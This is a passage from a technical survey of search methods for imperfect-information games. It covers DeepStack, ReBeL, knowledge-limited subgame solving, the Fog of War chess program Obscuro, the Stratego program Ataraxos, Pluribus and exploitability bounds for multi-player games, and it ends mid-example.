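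The evidence that the actual program plays well therefore comes from testing. In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 milli big blinds per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands set for each player, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm note that these players did not specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em, and that DeepStack was never shown to beat the best earlier programs.

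Local best response, an adversary that had won more than three big blinds per hand from earlier programs, lost at least 0.35 per hand to DeepStack in every setting the researchers tried. It lost 0.6 per hand in a setting that targeted the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its network.

This makes large, simple flaws less likely, but local best response looks only one action ahead and can miss better plans. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a player who always calls. A best response to that player waits for all the shared cards, then bets everything with the better half of its hands, and wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bet too early and won 34. It won 49 when made to wait until the third betting round, and 50 when made to wait until the last.

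The belief-based way of evaluating leaves needs a network with many more inputs and outputs than the other way. Brown and colleagues point out that a belief-based network for hold'em takes more than 2,000 inputs and returns more than 1,000 outputs, while their own test network for Modicum took 34 inputs and returned four outputs. But the belief-based approach does not depend on a blueprint, so a program can use it to learn a game from scratch.

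### ReBeL: learning the values through self-play

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, criticise DeepStack for training on random situations, which they compare to learning Go by placing stones at random. Most of these situations would never come up between good players. Their program, ReBeL, learns from situations that arise when it plays itself, as AlphaZero does.

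To explain how this is possible in poker, they imagine a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how often she would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for her actual card. Everyone can then update the probability that she holds each card, so all information about the game is public.

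If everyone knows both players' strategies, this game is strategically the same as the ordinary one. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, and each move consists of 156 probabilities. Searching every possible move would be infeasible, but CFR can solve the ordinary version and use the public probabilities to evaluate its leaves.

ReBeL's training loop has five steps.

1. **Build a limited subgame.** It begins at the current public belief state, which at first is the start of the game.
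2. **Solve it with CFR.** On every iteration, the program works out the beliefs at each leaf under the current strategies and asks the value network for each hand's value there.
3. **Store the results.** The average value of each hand at the start of the subgame becomes a training example. The program can also store the strategies to train a second network, which gives later searches a better starting point.
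4. **Move on from a random iteration.** The program picks one iteration at random and uses its strategies to choose a leaf, with some random moves for variety. The beliefs at that leaf become the start of the next subgame.
5. **Repeat and retrain.** The process continues to the end of the game, and the networks learn from the stored examples.

The random iteration in the fourth step matters because CFR's early strategies can differ greatly from the final average. The search runs the network on the beliefs from every iteration, so the network has to be accurate for all of them.

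ReBeL also uses a random iteration in real play, but for a different reason. It cannot know the true public belief state, because a real opponent does not announce her strategy. Suppose it is Player 2 in the rock-paper-scissors example and runs CFR, which estimates that Player 1 plays 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Always playing paper is a best response to this estimate, but an opponent who knew the algorithm could beat it every time with scissors, which is the familiar weakness of unsafe subgame solving.

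Instead, ReBeL stops at a random iteration and assumes that both players have followed the strategies from that iteration. The strategy it stops on might be to always play rock, which would be a bad strategy if it were fixed. But the opponent doesn't know which iteration ReBeL will pick, even though she may know the algorithm, so it is enough for rock to come up 40% of the time across the possible stopping points, with paper and scissors also in the right proportions.

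Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that this approximates an equilibrium on average, without using a gadget or alternative payoffs. The proof assumes that the value network is accurate and that each search runs enough iterations. Stopping at an early iteration could produce very poor play, so they use a version of CFR that gives early iterations little weight.

In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 milli big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Kim had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus. ReBeL also beat Slumbot by 45 milli big blinds per hand, compared with 11 for Modicum, and beat local best response by 881.

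ReBeL's exploitability was measured directly in smaller games. In three versions of liar's dice, it was at most 0.015 to 0.024, depending on the version, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game. In a version of hold'em where betting starts in the third round, ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful there.

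Student of Games, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, also combines self-play with belief-based values. Its search starts with a small tree and expands it towards promising moves, as AlphaZero's does, while a form of CFR updates the strategies. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly hidden player. It beat Slumbot at poker but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

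### When separate searches form one strategy

A program that searches at every move never produces a complete strategy, so its choices may be inconsistent with one another. Šustr and colleagues call such a program sound if its average winnings against any opponent are at least as high as those of a fixed equilibrium strategy. They also allow for approximate equilibria and for programs that meet this standard only after a certain number of games. To determine which programs qualify, they define three levels of consistency.

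Local consistency means that each choice belongs to some equilibrium, though not necessarily the same one. In chess or Go, this is enough if every choice comes from an equilibrium that prescribes good play in all positions, even those that should never arise. A chess program can therefore start a new search at every move without storing the previous one.

With hidden information, a locally consistent program can still be exploited. In the matching game described earlier, Player 2 acts in one of two situations and needs to pick heads half the time on average across them. One equilibrium always picks heads in the first situation and tails in the second. Another picks heads half the time in both. If a program follows the first equilibrium in the first situation and the second equilibrium in the second, it picks heads 75% of the time, and an opponent can exploit it by always picking heads.

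Šustr and colleagues found this problem in Online Outcome Sampling, an algorithm that runs CFR on the whole game but concentrates on the current situation. Its developers had claimed it would converge to an equilibrium with enough search time. In the matching game, each search produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001. But the strategy that combined its choices from both situations still had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations. More computation did not help, because each search converged to a different equilibrium.

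Global consistency means that all the choices a program has made so far fit a single equilibrium, though which one may depend on the order of events. The program that picks heads in whichever situation it meets first is an example. An opponent can exploit it in the first game, but its average payoff over *k* games is still at least

*u*\* − ε − *n*Δ/*k*

where *u*\* is the value of the game, ε is how far the equilibrium is from exact, *n* is the program's number of information sets and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In no-limit hold'em, *n* is so large that the bound says nothing useful about any number of hands that people could play.

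Strong global consistency requires a program's choices to all come from one equilibrium that is fixed in advance, even if nobody has written it down. A program that meets this standard is sound from the first game. A globally consistent program also meets it if its choices do not depend on earlier games. Safe re-solving can meet the standard because the stored values link each new solution to the previous one. Šustr and colleagues give DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL as examples.

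This describes the method underlying DeepStack and Libratus better than it describes the programs that played. DeepStack left out most bet sizes, and Libratus used estimated payoffs and changed its blueprint overnight. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues say that all earlier search programs for games with hidden information used unsafe search at least in part, because the extra constraints of safe search hurt performance.

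Consistency also affects how researchers can measure exploitability. They often query a program for its strategy in every situation, combine the results and compute a best response. For the program that picks heads in the first situation it is given, this wrongly gives an exploitability of zero. The measurement is reliable only if the program would return the same strategies regardless of the order of the queries and any games it had played before.

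## Search when the hidden possibilities are too many to list

DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL can search because they can list every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands and about 1.6 million ways to deal one to each player. Other games have far more hidden possibilities. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's type stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³.

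In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, so a player wins by capturing the king. According to Zhang and Sandholm, a player's information set often contains a million positions and can contain a billion.

### The step that fails

Ordinary subgame solving fails at its first step, finding the starting positions. To build a subgame that is closed under both players' information, a program starts with the positions consistent with its own observations. It adds every position the opponent could not distinguish from one of those, then every position it could not itself distinguish from one of the new ones, and repeats until it finds no more. The result is the common-knowledge set, which in poker is the public state.

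In hold'em the process stops at the 1.6 million deals because both players see every bet, but in Fog of War chess it can continue almost indefinitely. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after two moves per side, that look nothing alike but belong to the same set. A chain of nine links joins them, and each link connects two positions that one of the players cannot tell apart.

They also estimate how large the common-knowledge set can get. Suppose both players advance all their pawns until they block each other, then rearrange their other pieces behind the pawns. Each player has about 2 × 10⁹ possible arrangements, so the set has at least 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. Even checking whether a particular position belongs to the set may require listing much of it.

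Search with belief-based values has the same difficulty, because a public belief state must assign a probability to everything each player might be hiding. Sokota, Farina and colleagues point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) that in a game with no public information, the "subgame" is the entire game, so there is no reason to wait until play to solve it.

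A player's own information set is usually much smaller. Over 1,000 games, Zhang and Sandholm's program had an average of 17,264 positions to consider. The number is this low because good players work to find out where the enemy pieces are. A program can list that many positions, but it cannot list every position that the opponent might think it considers possible.

### Knowledge-limited solving

Zhang and Sandholm's earlier paper, *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed stopping the chain after its first links. In its example, chance picks a number from 1 to 5, and the players then play matching pennies with payoffs that depend on the number. Player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and Player 2 cannot tell 2 from 3. Suppose Player 1 knows that the number is 1 or 2 and wants to re-solve.

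| Number | Why it might matter to Player 1 | Ordinary subgame solving | Knowledge-limited solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | She considers it possible | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 | If the number is 2, Player 2 considers 3 possible | Keeps it | Keeps only its effect on Player 2's payoffs |
| 4 | If the number were 3, she would consider 4 possible | Keeps it | Discards it |
| 5 | No chain leads to it | Discards it | Discards it |

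The method fixes Player 1's strategy at 3 and 4 to the blueprint's. Player 2's payoff at 3 then depends only on his own choice, so the solver can replace that branch with one number for heads and one for tails. Player 1 knows that Player 2 has ruled out 4, so the solver drops 4. With a million numbers linked in the same way, ordinary solving would need to consider all of them, while knowledge-limited solving would never consider more than four.

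This saving means giving up the safety guarantee. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to Player 1. The players then play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and Player 2 wins if the coins match. The number doesn't affect the payoffs. Player 1's blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so Player 2 can win 0.04 per round on average by always playing heads.

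If Player 1 sees 37 and re-solves, the solver holds her strategy for the other 99 numbers fixed. Always playing tails on 37 would lower her overall rate of heads to 51.48%, which is closer to even, so the solver chooses it. The same happens for every other number. Each change would reduce the overall error if it were the only one, but all 100 together overshoot, and she plays tails every time. Player 2 can then win every round by playing tails too.

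Ordinary solving would have kept all 100 numbers in one subgame and balanced them against each other.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* offers some ways to restore safety. A program can save each solution into its blueprint and use it only in later games, so that the opponent's play in the current game does not determine which correction the program applies. Or it can limit how often it departs from the blueprint, which in the example with 100 numbers means using the new solution 1% of the time. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee. If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, no equilibrium strategy can exploit the re-solved strategy, so an opponent can exploit it only by becoming exploitable herself.

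The researchers found no overcorrection in the standard games they tested, even without these precautions. They deliberately weakened the blueprints by requiring a minimum probability for every action, re-solved at every information set, and computed exploitability exactly. Payoffs in the table range from −1 to 1.

| Game | Blueprint's exploitability | After knowledge-limited solving |
|---|---|---|
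| Liar's dice, one five-sided die each | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Goofspiel, four cards, random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Dark Hex, 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Matching pennies with a chain of 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability rose only in the last game, which the researchers designed to illustrate the method. When they started from exact equilibria instead, exploitability stayed at zero in every game. The results are encouraging, but all the games are small enough to solve outright, so they don't require knowledge-limited solving.

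### Obscuro

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, uses a modified version of this method. In terms of the example, it keeps the branch for 3 and recomputes Player 1's strategy there instead of freezing it. This lets the program search for bluffs that take many moves to pay off, since it keeps track of what it would have done in positions that only the opponent still considers possible. Before each move it does the following:

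1. It updates its list of all positions consistent with what it has seen. If the tree saved from its last search contains fewer than 256 of them, it adds others at random, and assumes that the opponent could see the whole board in those.
2. It cuts the tree down to the knowledge-limited subgame and adds a gadget at the start. The alternative payoffs come from the previous search, whose solution also serves as the blueprint.
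3. One processor thread solves the tree with a fast variant of CFR while two others keep enlarging it. To decide where to add positions, one player follows the current strategy and the other explores, partly with a rule like PUCT. The players swap roles after each addition.
4. The chess program Stockfish evaluates each new position as though both players could see everything.
5. When time runs out, Obscuro chooses among at most three moves. It randomises only if its new strategy promises at least as much as it expected before the search, and otherwise plays the most likely move.

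With five seconds per move, the average tree contained about a million positions and looked 10.7 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Zhang and Sandholm prove that enlarging the tree this way leads to an equilibrium if the search has unlimited time, but the proof does not cover the positions that the knowledge limit discards.

Step 4 is also unsound in theory, because a single value per position cannot reflect how the opponent would adapt. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* defends this shortcut on two practical grounds. The material on the board largely determines the value of a chess position, and a deeper search gives the opponent more chances to adapt inside the tree.

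All the evidence for Obscuro's strength comes from matches. It scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm built in 2021. That program had lost 9–1 to the top-rated human of the time. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people with a range of ratings. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked player 16–4 over two days, which gave the player a night to study the first ten games.

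Zhang and Sandholm did not measure Obscuro's exploitability, and they note that a comparison before and after search is hard even to define. Obscuro never has a strategy for the whole game, so there is no blueprint whose exploitability search could raise or lower.

Further matches show how much each part of the program contributes. In each row below, the full program played against a version missing one part, with five seconds per move.

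| What the weaker version lacked | Full program's score |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's evaluation (replaced by a count of material and visible squares) | 81.9% |
| The limits on randomising | 70.2% |
| Recomputing strategies that the older method froze | 58.0% |
| Having only one player explore when enlarging the tree | 53.3% |
| Giving likelier starting positions more weight in the gadget | 53.3% |

The version with the crude evaluation scored 55% against the 2021 program, so better search roughly made up for the loss of a world-class chess evaluation.

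The second row shows how match results can diverge from exploitability. A Fog of War player who never randomised would be easy to beat once the opponent knew the strategy, because the opponent would in effect see the whole board. Obscuro's limits on randomising helped so much because the solver's probabilities fluctuate, and sampling from them sometimes produces a poor move. But the opponent in this test was another fixed program, which could not learn to predict Obscuro's moves.

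Longer searches helped, though less and less. Zhang and Sandholm played 10,000 games for each doubling of the time per move.

| Time per move | Score against half the time | Approximate Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
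| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Increasing search 256-fold adds about 240 Elo points. The gain per doubling falls by almost two thirds and then seems to level off, at least up to 16 seconds.

### Search as one more step of training

Obscuro still has to list every position that could be the current one, which is infeasible in Stratego. Search based on update equivalence, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids building a subgame. A learning algorithm repeatedly updates a policy to make it slightly better. Search can make one such update, for the current decision only. The two are update equivalent if search picks each action with the probability that the learning algorithm's next policy would give it.

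The procedure is short. The program samples a hidden state that fits what it has seen, on the assumption that both players have followed the current policy. It tries each legal action from that state and uses the policy to play out the rest of the game. After many samples, it has an average result *q*(*a*) for each action. It then chooses new probabilities π′ to maximise

Σ π′(*a*) *q*(*a*) − (1/*s*) · KL(π′, π) − α · KL(π′, ρ)

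The first term rewards actions that did well. The second penalises moving away from the current policy π, and a larger step size *s* weakens this penalty. The third pulls the new policy towards a reference policy ρ, such as choosing at random. This rule is called magnetic mirror descent, and ρ is called the magnet.

Suppose the current policy plays one action 60% of the time and another 40%, and their average results in the sampled games are 0 and 0.2. With *s* = 5, α = 0.1 and a magnet that gives both actions equal probability, the updated policy plays the first action 40% of the time and the second 60%. Without the penalties, the program would always play the second action, which in games with hidden information can lead to the cycling seen in plain self-play.

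As the number of samples grows, the search result converges to the learning algorithm's update, so that algorithm's guarantees also apply to the search. For cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues prove that a small enough step without the magnet never lowers the expected payoff. They have no comparable proof for zero-sum games, where they rely on experiments in which magnetic mirror descent reliably approaches equilibrium.

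They also estimated exploitability in two small games, versions of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. The blueprint moved at random, and the search used only ten sampled states. An adversary trained to exploit the blueprint scored 74 against it in Hex and 78 in noughts and crosses, on a scale from 0 to 100. With search, both figures fell only to 50, because one update at each decision could not make up for a random blueprint. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability. Magnetic mirror descent did much better when the researchers used it for training instead. After 10 million steps, adversaries scored 20 and 15 against the resulting policies, which used no search.

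### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues presented in 2025, starts from a much stronger blueprint. One network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and predicts the result. Both learn by self-play, and the training cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train. It used essentially no search and did not reach the level of the best human players.

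A third network, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on self-play games, where they knew what the hidden pieces were. It predicts one piece at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so the program gets a complete and plausible arrangement without having to list the alternatives.

In its main match, Ataraxos simulated 1,000 continuations before each move, each up to 40 moves long, and used the network's predictions to evaluate the final positions. It then applied one regularised update and sampled its move from the result. This took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor. The initial arrangement came from the network without search.

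The belief network describes what an opponent would hold if she played like Ataraxos, and the sampled games assume that she will keep playing that way. Unsafe subgame solving makes the same kind of assumption. The method relies on the penalty for moving away from the blueprint, rather than on a gadget, for protection if the assumption is wrong.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. According to the Ataraxos game archive, Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, and he could look for weaknesses from game to game. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. These results don't rule out exploitable flaws, because 20 games give even an expert limited opportunity to find one, and KataGo's record shows that amateurs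 can miss flaws that a trained adversary finds.

Sokota and colleagues measured the contribution of search separately, by playing versions of the program against a fixed reference opponent.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 continuations of 40 moves (used in the match) | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, but with beliefs that assume a random opponent | 1.07 | 2,148 |
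| The same as in the match, but with no penalty for leaving the blueprint | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Search added about 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 67% against the network alone. The researchers warn that Elo is only a rough guide in Stratego, because good players randomise a lot, which narrows the differences between them. Still, most of the program's strength clearly comes from training.

The last row matters most for any use of search with learned opponents. Without the penalty, the program was 362 points weaker with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to quirks of its own network, finding moves that work only against an opponent with the same quirks.

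A second comparison comes from Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per side. The belief network was not ready when the matches began, so the program first played without search. It beat three of the world's four top-ranked players over 50 games each. The closest of these matches was against Niemeijer, whom it beat 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws. The program's score rose from 55% to 67%, even though Niemeijer now had experience of its style. But the standard error of that difference is about nine percentage points, so these two series alone cannot establish that search helped.

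Because the search imitates a single update, more computing time makes that update more accurate but cannot improve the strategy beyond it. Sokota and colleagues suggest combining their approach with knowledge-limited solving, which could keep improving the strategy for as long as there is time.

### Continuing to train during play

Kubicek and colleagues' August 2026 method goes further by continuing to train during play, making many updates instead of one. The program copies its network, trains the copy on games that start from the current situation, and discards the changes when the game ends. Keeping the changes made play worse in other situations, because the whole strategy shares one network.

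They also found a way to use the resolving gadget without building it. A small temporary network makes the opponent's extra decision, whether to enter the subgame or take the alternative payoff. Each round of training works as follows:

1. A belief network samples a starting state. It generates the sequence of actions that led there, so it needs no list of states.
2. The two players play out the game from that state.
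3. The temporary network compares the result of entering with the blueprint network's estimate of the alternative payoff, and adjusts the probability of entering.
4. The main network learns from the game in proportion to that probability. If the opponent would rarely enter from some state, play there has little effect on the strategy.

In a true gadget game, the starting states' weights must not depend on the opponent's earlier choices, but the states reached in self-play depend on both players' choices. Training therefore weights each of the belief network's examples by one over the probability of the opponent's choices in that example. The network also continues to learn during play, because every change in strategy changes which hidden states are likely.

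Kubicek and colleagues also studied a simpler protection that leaves out the gadget. They assume that the opponent followed the blueprint and rely on a magnet that stays fixed at the blueprint. Each player's objective includes a penalty of η times the KL divergence between their new strategy and their blueprint strategy. Let ε be the blueprint's exploitability, summed over both players.

At an equilibrium of this penalised game, neither player would gain by going back to the blueprint, where the penalty is zero. The most that the two players could have gained in payoffs by leaving it is ε, so the penalties they pay cannot add up to more than ε:

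η · (KL₁ + KL₂) ≤ ε

A small KL distance means that the probabilities have changed little, and payoffs can change only in proportion. If R is the largest possible payoff, the exploitability E of the new strategies satisfies

E ≤ ε + R√(4ε/η)

An exact equilibrium has ε = 0, so the bound guarantees that training leaves it unchanged. For an approximate equilibrium, the bound is loose. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, it is 0.01 + √0.04 = 0.21, which is 21 times the blueprint's exploitability. With η = 0.2, the value Kubicek and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 0.46. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would take a penalty of η = 400, which would hardly let the strategy change.

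The bound also assumes that the program re-solves the whole game. If it re-solves only a subgame and assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint, the bound holds within that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can rise by more than the bound, as Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed magnet limits the increase, while a gadget solved exactly with correct payoffs prevents any increase.

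They tested both methods by measuring exact exploitability in rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies. The blueprints they started from had exploitability below 0.02, so search could improve them only slightly but could make them much worse. With a fixed magnet, the strategy stayed close to equilibrium. When the magnet followed the strategy, as in ordinary training, play drifted towards a best response to the blueprint, and that response is highly exploitable. The gadget did badly at first, while the temporary network was still learning, and then its exploitability settled slightly above the blueprint's.

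In the small multi-move games, every method made the weakest blueprints less exploitable, with or without a gadget, but the gadget slightly worsened the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em.

For larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, Kubicek and colleagues could compare the methods only through matches. For a fair comparison, they gave the opponent's blueprint the same amount of extra time to train from the start of the game. Training on the current situation was a much better use of that time, with a win rate of over 80% in Battleship. Every version also did better than the kind of single update that Ataraxos uses. The methods without a gadget often won by more than the gadget method did, and knowledge-limited training got worse with more time. Neither finding shows which method is hardest to exploit, because the opponents never adapted to the methods.

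### Superhuman play without search

A program for Generals.io shows that search is not always necessary. In this online strategy game, players expand across a grid under fog of war and try to capture each other's base, making one move every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a network by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The network then ran on a laptop and chose its moves without search.

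It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public server. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues call this superhuman, and it is by the standard that applies to Obscuro and Ataraxos. The longer series also gave one expert 256 games to find a reliable way to win. Some of the advantage may come from speed, since half a second gives a person little time to think.

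Straka and colleagues did not try search, so their result does not show whether it would help. In Barrage Stratego, too, the network alone was already beating the best players before search was available. Self-play training was enough to beat the best humans in both games, but none of these matches can show whether it also produced a strategy that is hard to exploit.

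## Games with more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to zero

The safety theorem for subgame solving depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. This condition fails when a third player can take part of the winnings, or when both players can gain or lose together.

### How value moves between opponents

Li and Huang illustrated the problem in November 2026 with a one-move game for three players. The searcher chooses between an old and a new action, Player 2 chooses whether to stay or switch, and Player 3 makes no choice. The payoffs always sum to zero.

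| Searcher's action | Player 2's action | Searcher's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Player 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| New | Switch | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, the searcher takes the old action and Player 2 stays. This is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The new action also earns the searcher 0 if Player 2 stays, so a solver could return it as an equally good choice. But the new action moves 1 unit of payoff from Player 2 to Player 3. Player 2 then has a reason to switch, which brings Player 2's payoff back to 0 and lowers the searcher's by 1.

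A safety check on Player 2 would pass, because he can still earn at most 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, holding him to 0 would guarantee the searcher at least 0. Here the searcher can end up with −1, because Player 3 has gained 1. A program can detect the problem only by also checking Player 3's payoff.

The resolving gadget also becomes less reliable. It weights each starting position by the probability that chance and the searcher would lead there. In a three-player game, the weights for each opponent's decisions should also include the other opponent's probabilities. A gadget has only one set of weights, so in general it cannot be right for both opponents. In three-player Kuhn poker with a near-equilibrium blueprint, Li and Huang found that an opponent could appear to gain 0.74 antes by entering the subgame, even though no strategy had changed.

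### Pluribus

Equilibrium strategies are also less useful in these games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different one and takes their place in it, their positions will probably not be evenly spaced. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the players' strategies still form an equilibrium when each comes from a different one.

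For this reason, Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to beat strong human players consistently rather than to reach equilibrium. Pluribus computed its blueprint with a sampling form of CFR, as Libratus did. This took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round, unless an opponent's bet is far from any size in the blueprint. In later rounds it searches to the end of the hand, except that it stops earlier in the second round if more than two players remain. It then uses several continuations at each leaf, as Modicum does. Every player can choose the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often, respectively. Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, then plays the action for its actual hand.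 Searching a subgame takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13. It won by an average of 48 milli big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 milli big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude, because they did not adapt their play and had no information about who their opponents were.

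These results are good evidence that Pluribus was winning, but they give only a rough estimate of its win rate. The main test also left little opportunity to find weaknesses, because it had only a twelfth as many hands as professionals played against Libratus.

There is no proof that Pluribus is hard to exploit. With more than two players, CFR may not converge to an equilibrium, though it still guarantees that, over many rounds, each player does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. Pluribus's search also has no safety guarantee.

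### A certificate for one update

Li and Huang have since proved a conditional guarantee for games with any number of players. It concerns the best-response gap of a profile, which is a set of strategies, one for each player. The gap is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

Suppose the searcher changes its strategy in one subgame and everything else stays the same. If σ is the old profile and σ′ the new one, then

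Gap(σ′) ≤ Gap(σ) + A + Θ + ΣM + ε

The program can calculate all four added terms once it has the update:

- A, the activation term, is how much more the searcher could win from the blueprint opponents by changing only its play in this subgame. If the update collects this value, another player may lose it and then have more to gain by changing strategy.
- Θ, the structural tax, limits how much the update can change the players' total payoff. It allows for updates that hurt an opponent without helping anyone. It is zero whenever the payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in poker when the house takes no cut.
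- ΣM adds up the opponents' margin deficits. An opponent has a deficit if she could earn more in the subgame against the update than she would if everyone followed the blueprint. The excess for each of her information sets counts in proportion to the probability that chance and the other players would lead there.
- ε, the solve error, is the part of A that the update fails to collect.

The proof uses the fact that a player's gain from changing strategy is the difference between their best possible payoff and their current one. This gain can grow because the best possible payoff rises or because the current payoff falls. For an opponent, the rise is at most her own margin deficit. If the total payoff is constant, whatever she loses goes to the other players. The searcher gained A − ε, and each of the other opponents gained at most their own margin deficit. If the total can change, Θ accounts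 for the change.

The searcher's best possible payoff does not change, because its opponents play the same strategies as before. Its gain from changing strategy can therefore rise by at most ε.

In the three-player example, Player 3 has a margin deficit of 1 and every other term in the bound is zero. The gap can therefore rise by at most 1, and it does rise by 1.

### Keeping the blueprint when the check fails

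With the certificate, a program can re-solve the subgame, calculate the bound, and use the new strategy only if the bound is within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the blueprint.

Li and Huang tested this on three-player Leduc hold'em and on Kuhn poker with three to six players. They called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. They also used a tighter form of the bound that accounts for how much each player could already gain by deviating from the blueprint.

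The experiments compared the standard gadget with a version that weights starting positions by every player's blueprint probabilities. They also tested a cruder method, which plays a best response to opponents who follow the blueprint.

| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates the check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, three players | Best response | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn, three players | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
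| Kuhn, three players | Reweighted gadget | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc, three players | Best response | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc, three players | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc, three players | Reweighted gadget | 2% | 87% |
| Kuhn, six players | Best response | 100% | 0% |
| Kuhn, six players | Standard gadget | 36% | 64% |

Li and Huang report that uncertified updates did harm in 12% to 100% of cases, but this range comes from the best-response method, which few people would use in practice. The standard gadget did much less harm, especially in Leduc. The six-player percentages come from only 11 updates per method.

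The check accepted no harmful updates, as the theorem guarantees, but it also rejected many harmless ones. In three-player Kuhn, 71% of the standard gadget's updates were harmless, and the check accepted only 41%. With a tolerance of zero, it accepted none of them in Kuhn and 47% in Leduc.

A less strict alternative is to move only part of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy. In three-player Kuhn poker, moving a quarter of the way cut the standard gadget's harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but it also cut the searcher's average gain by about three quarters.

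The bounds for successive updates add up, so ten updates that each pass with a bound of 0.02 could together raise the gap by as much as 0.2. A program that re-solves during play has to count the updates in every subgame it might reach.

In six-player Kuhn, the check took 27.2 seconds, compared with 170 minutes to solve the gadget. However, calculating the gap exactly for the whole game took about as long as the check. The check saves time over the exact calculation only when the subgame is a small part of the game. When Li and Huang kept the subgame the same size and enlarged the rest of the game, the check still took about 2 milliseconds, while the time for the exact calculation rose from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

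Six-player Kuhn has only seven cards and one betting round, yet the solve took almost three hours, so the method is far from practical play. Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only subgames that the program solves to the end. Early in a hand, when several players remain, Pluribus stops its search before the end. An opponent's best response might then not be among the four continuations Pluribus considers, and the check could underestimate how much that opponent could win.

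### When a larger gap does no harm

The best-response gap can rise even when the searcher's strategy has not become easier to exploit. Li and Huang show this with a two-player zero-sum game. The opponent moves first and can either end the game and win 1 from the searcher, or enter a subgame. In the subgame, only the searcher has a choice, and can either draw or win 1 from the opponent.

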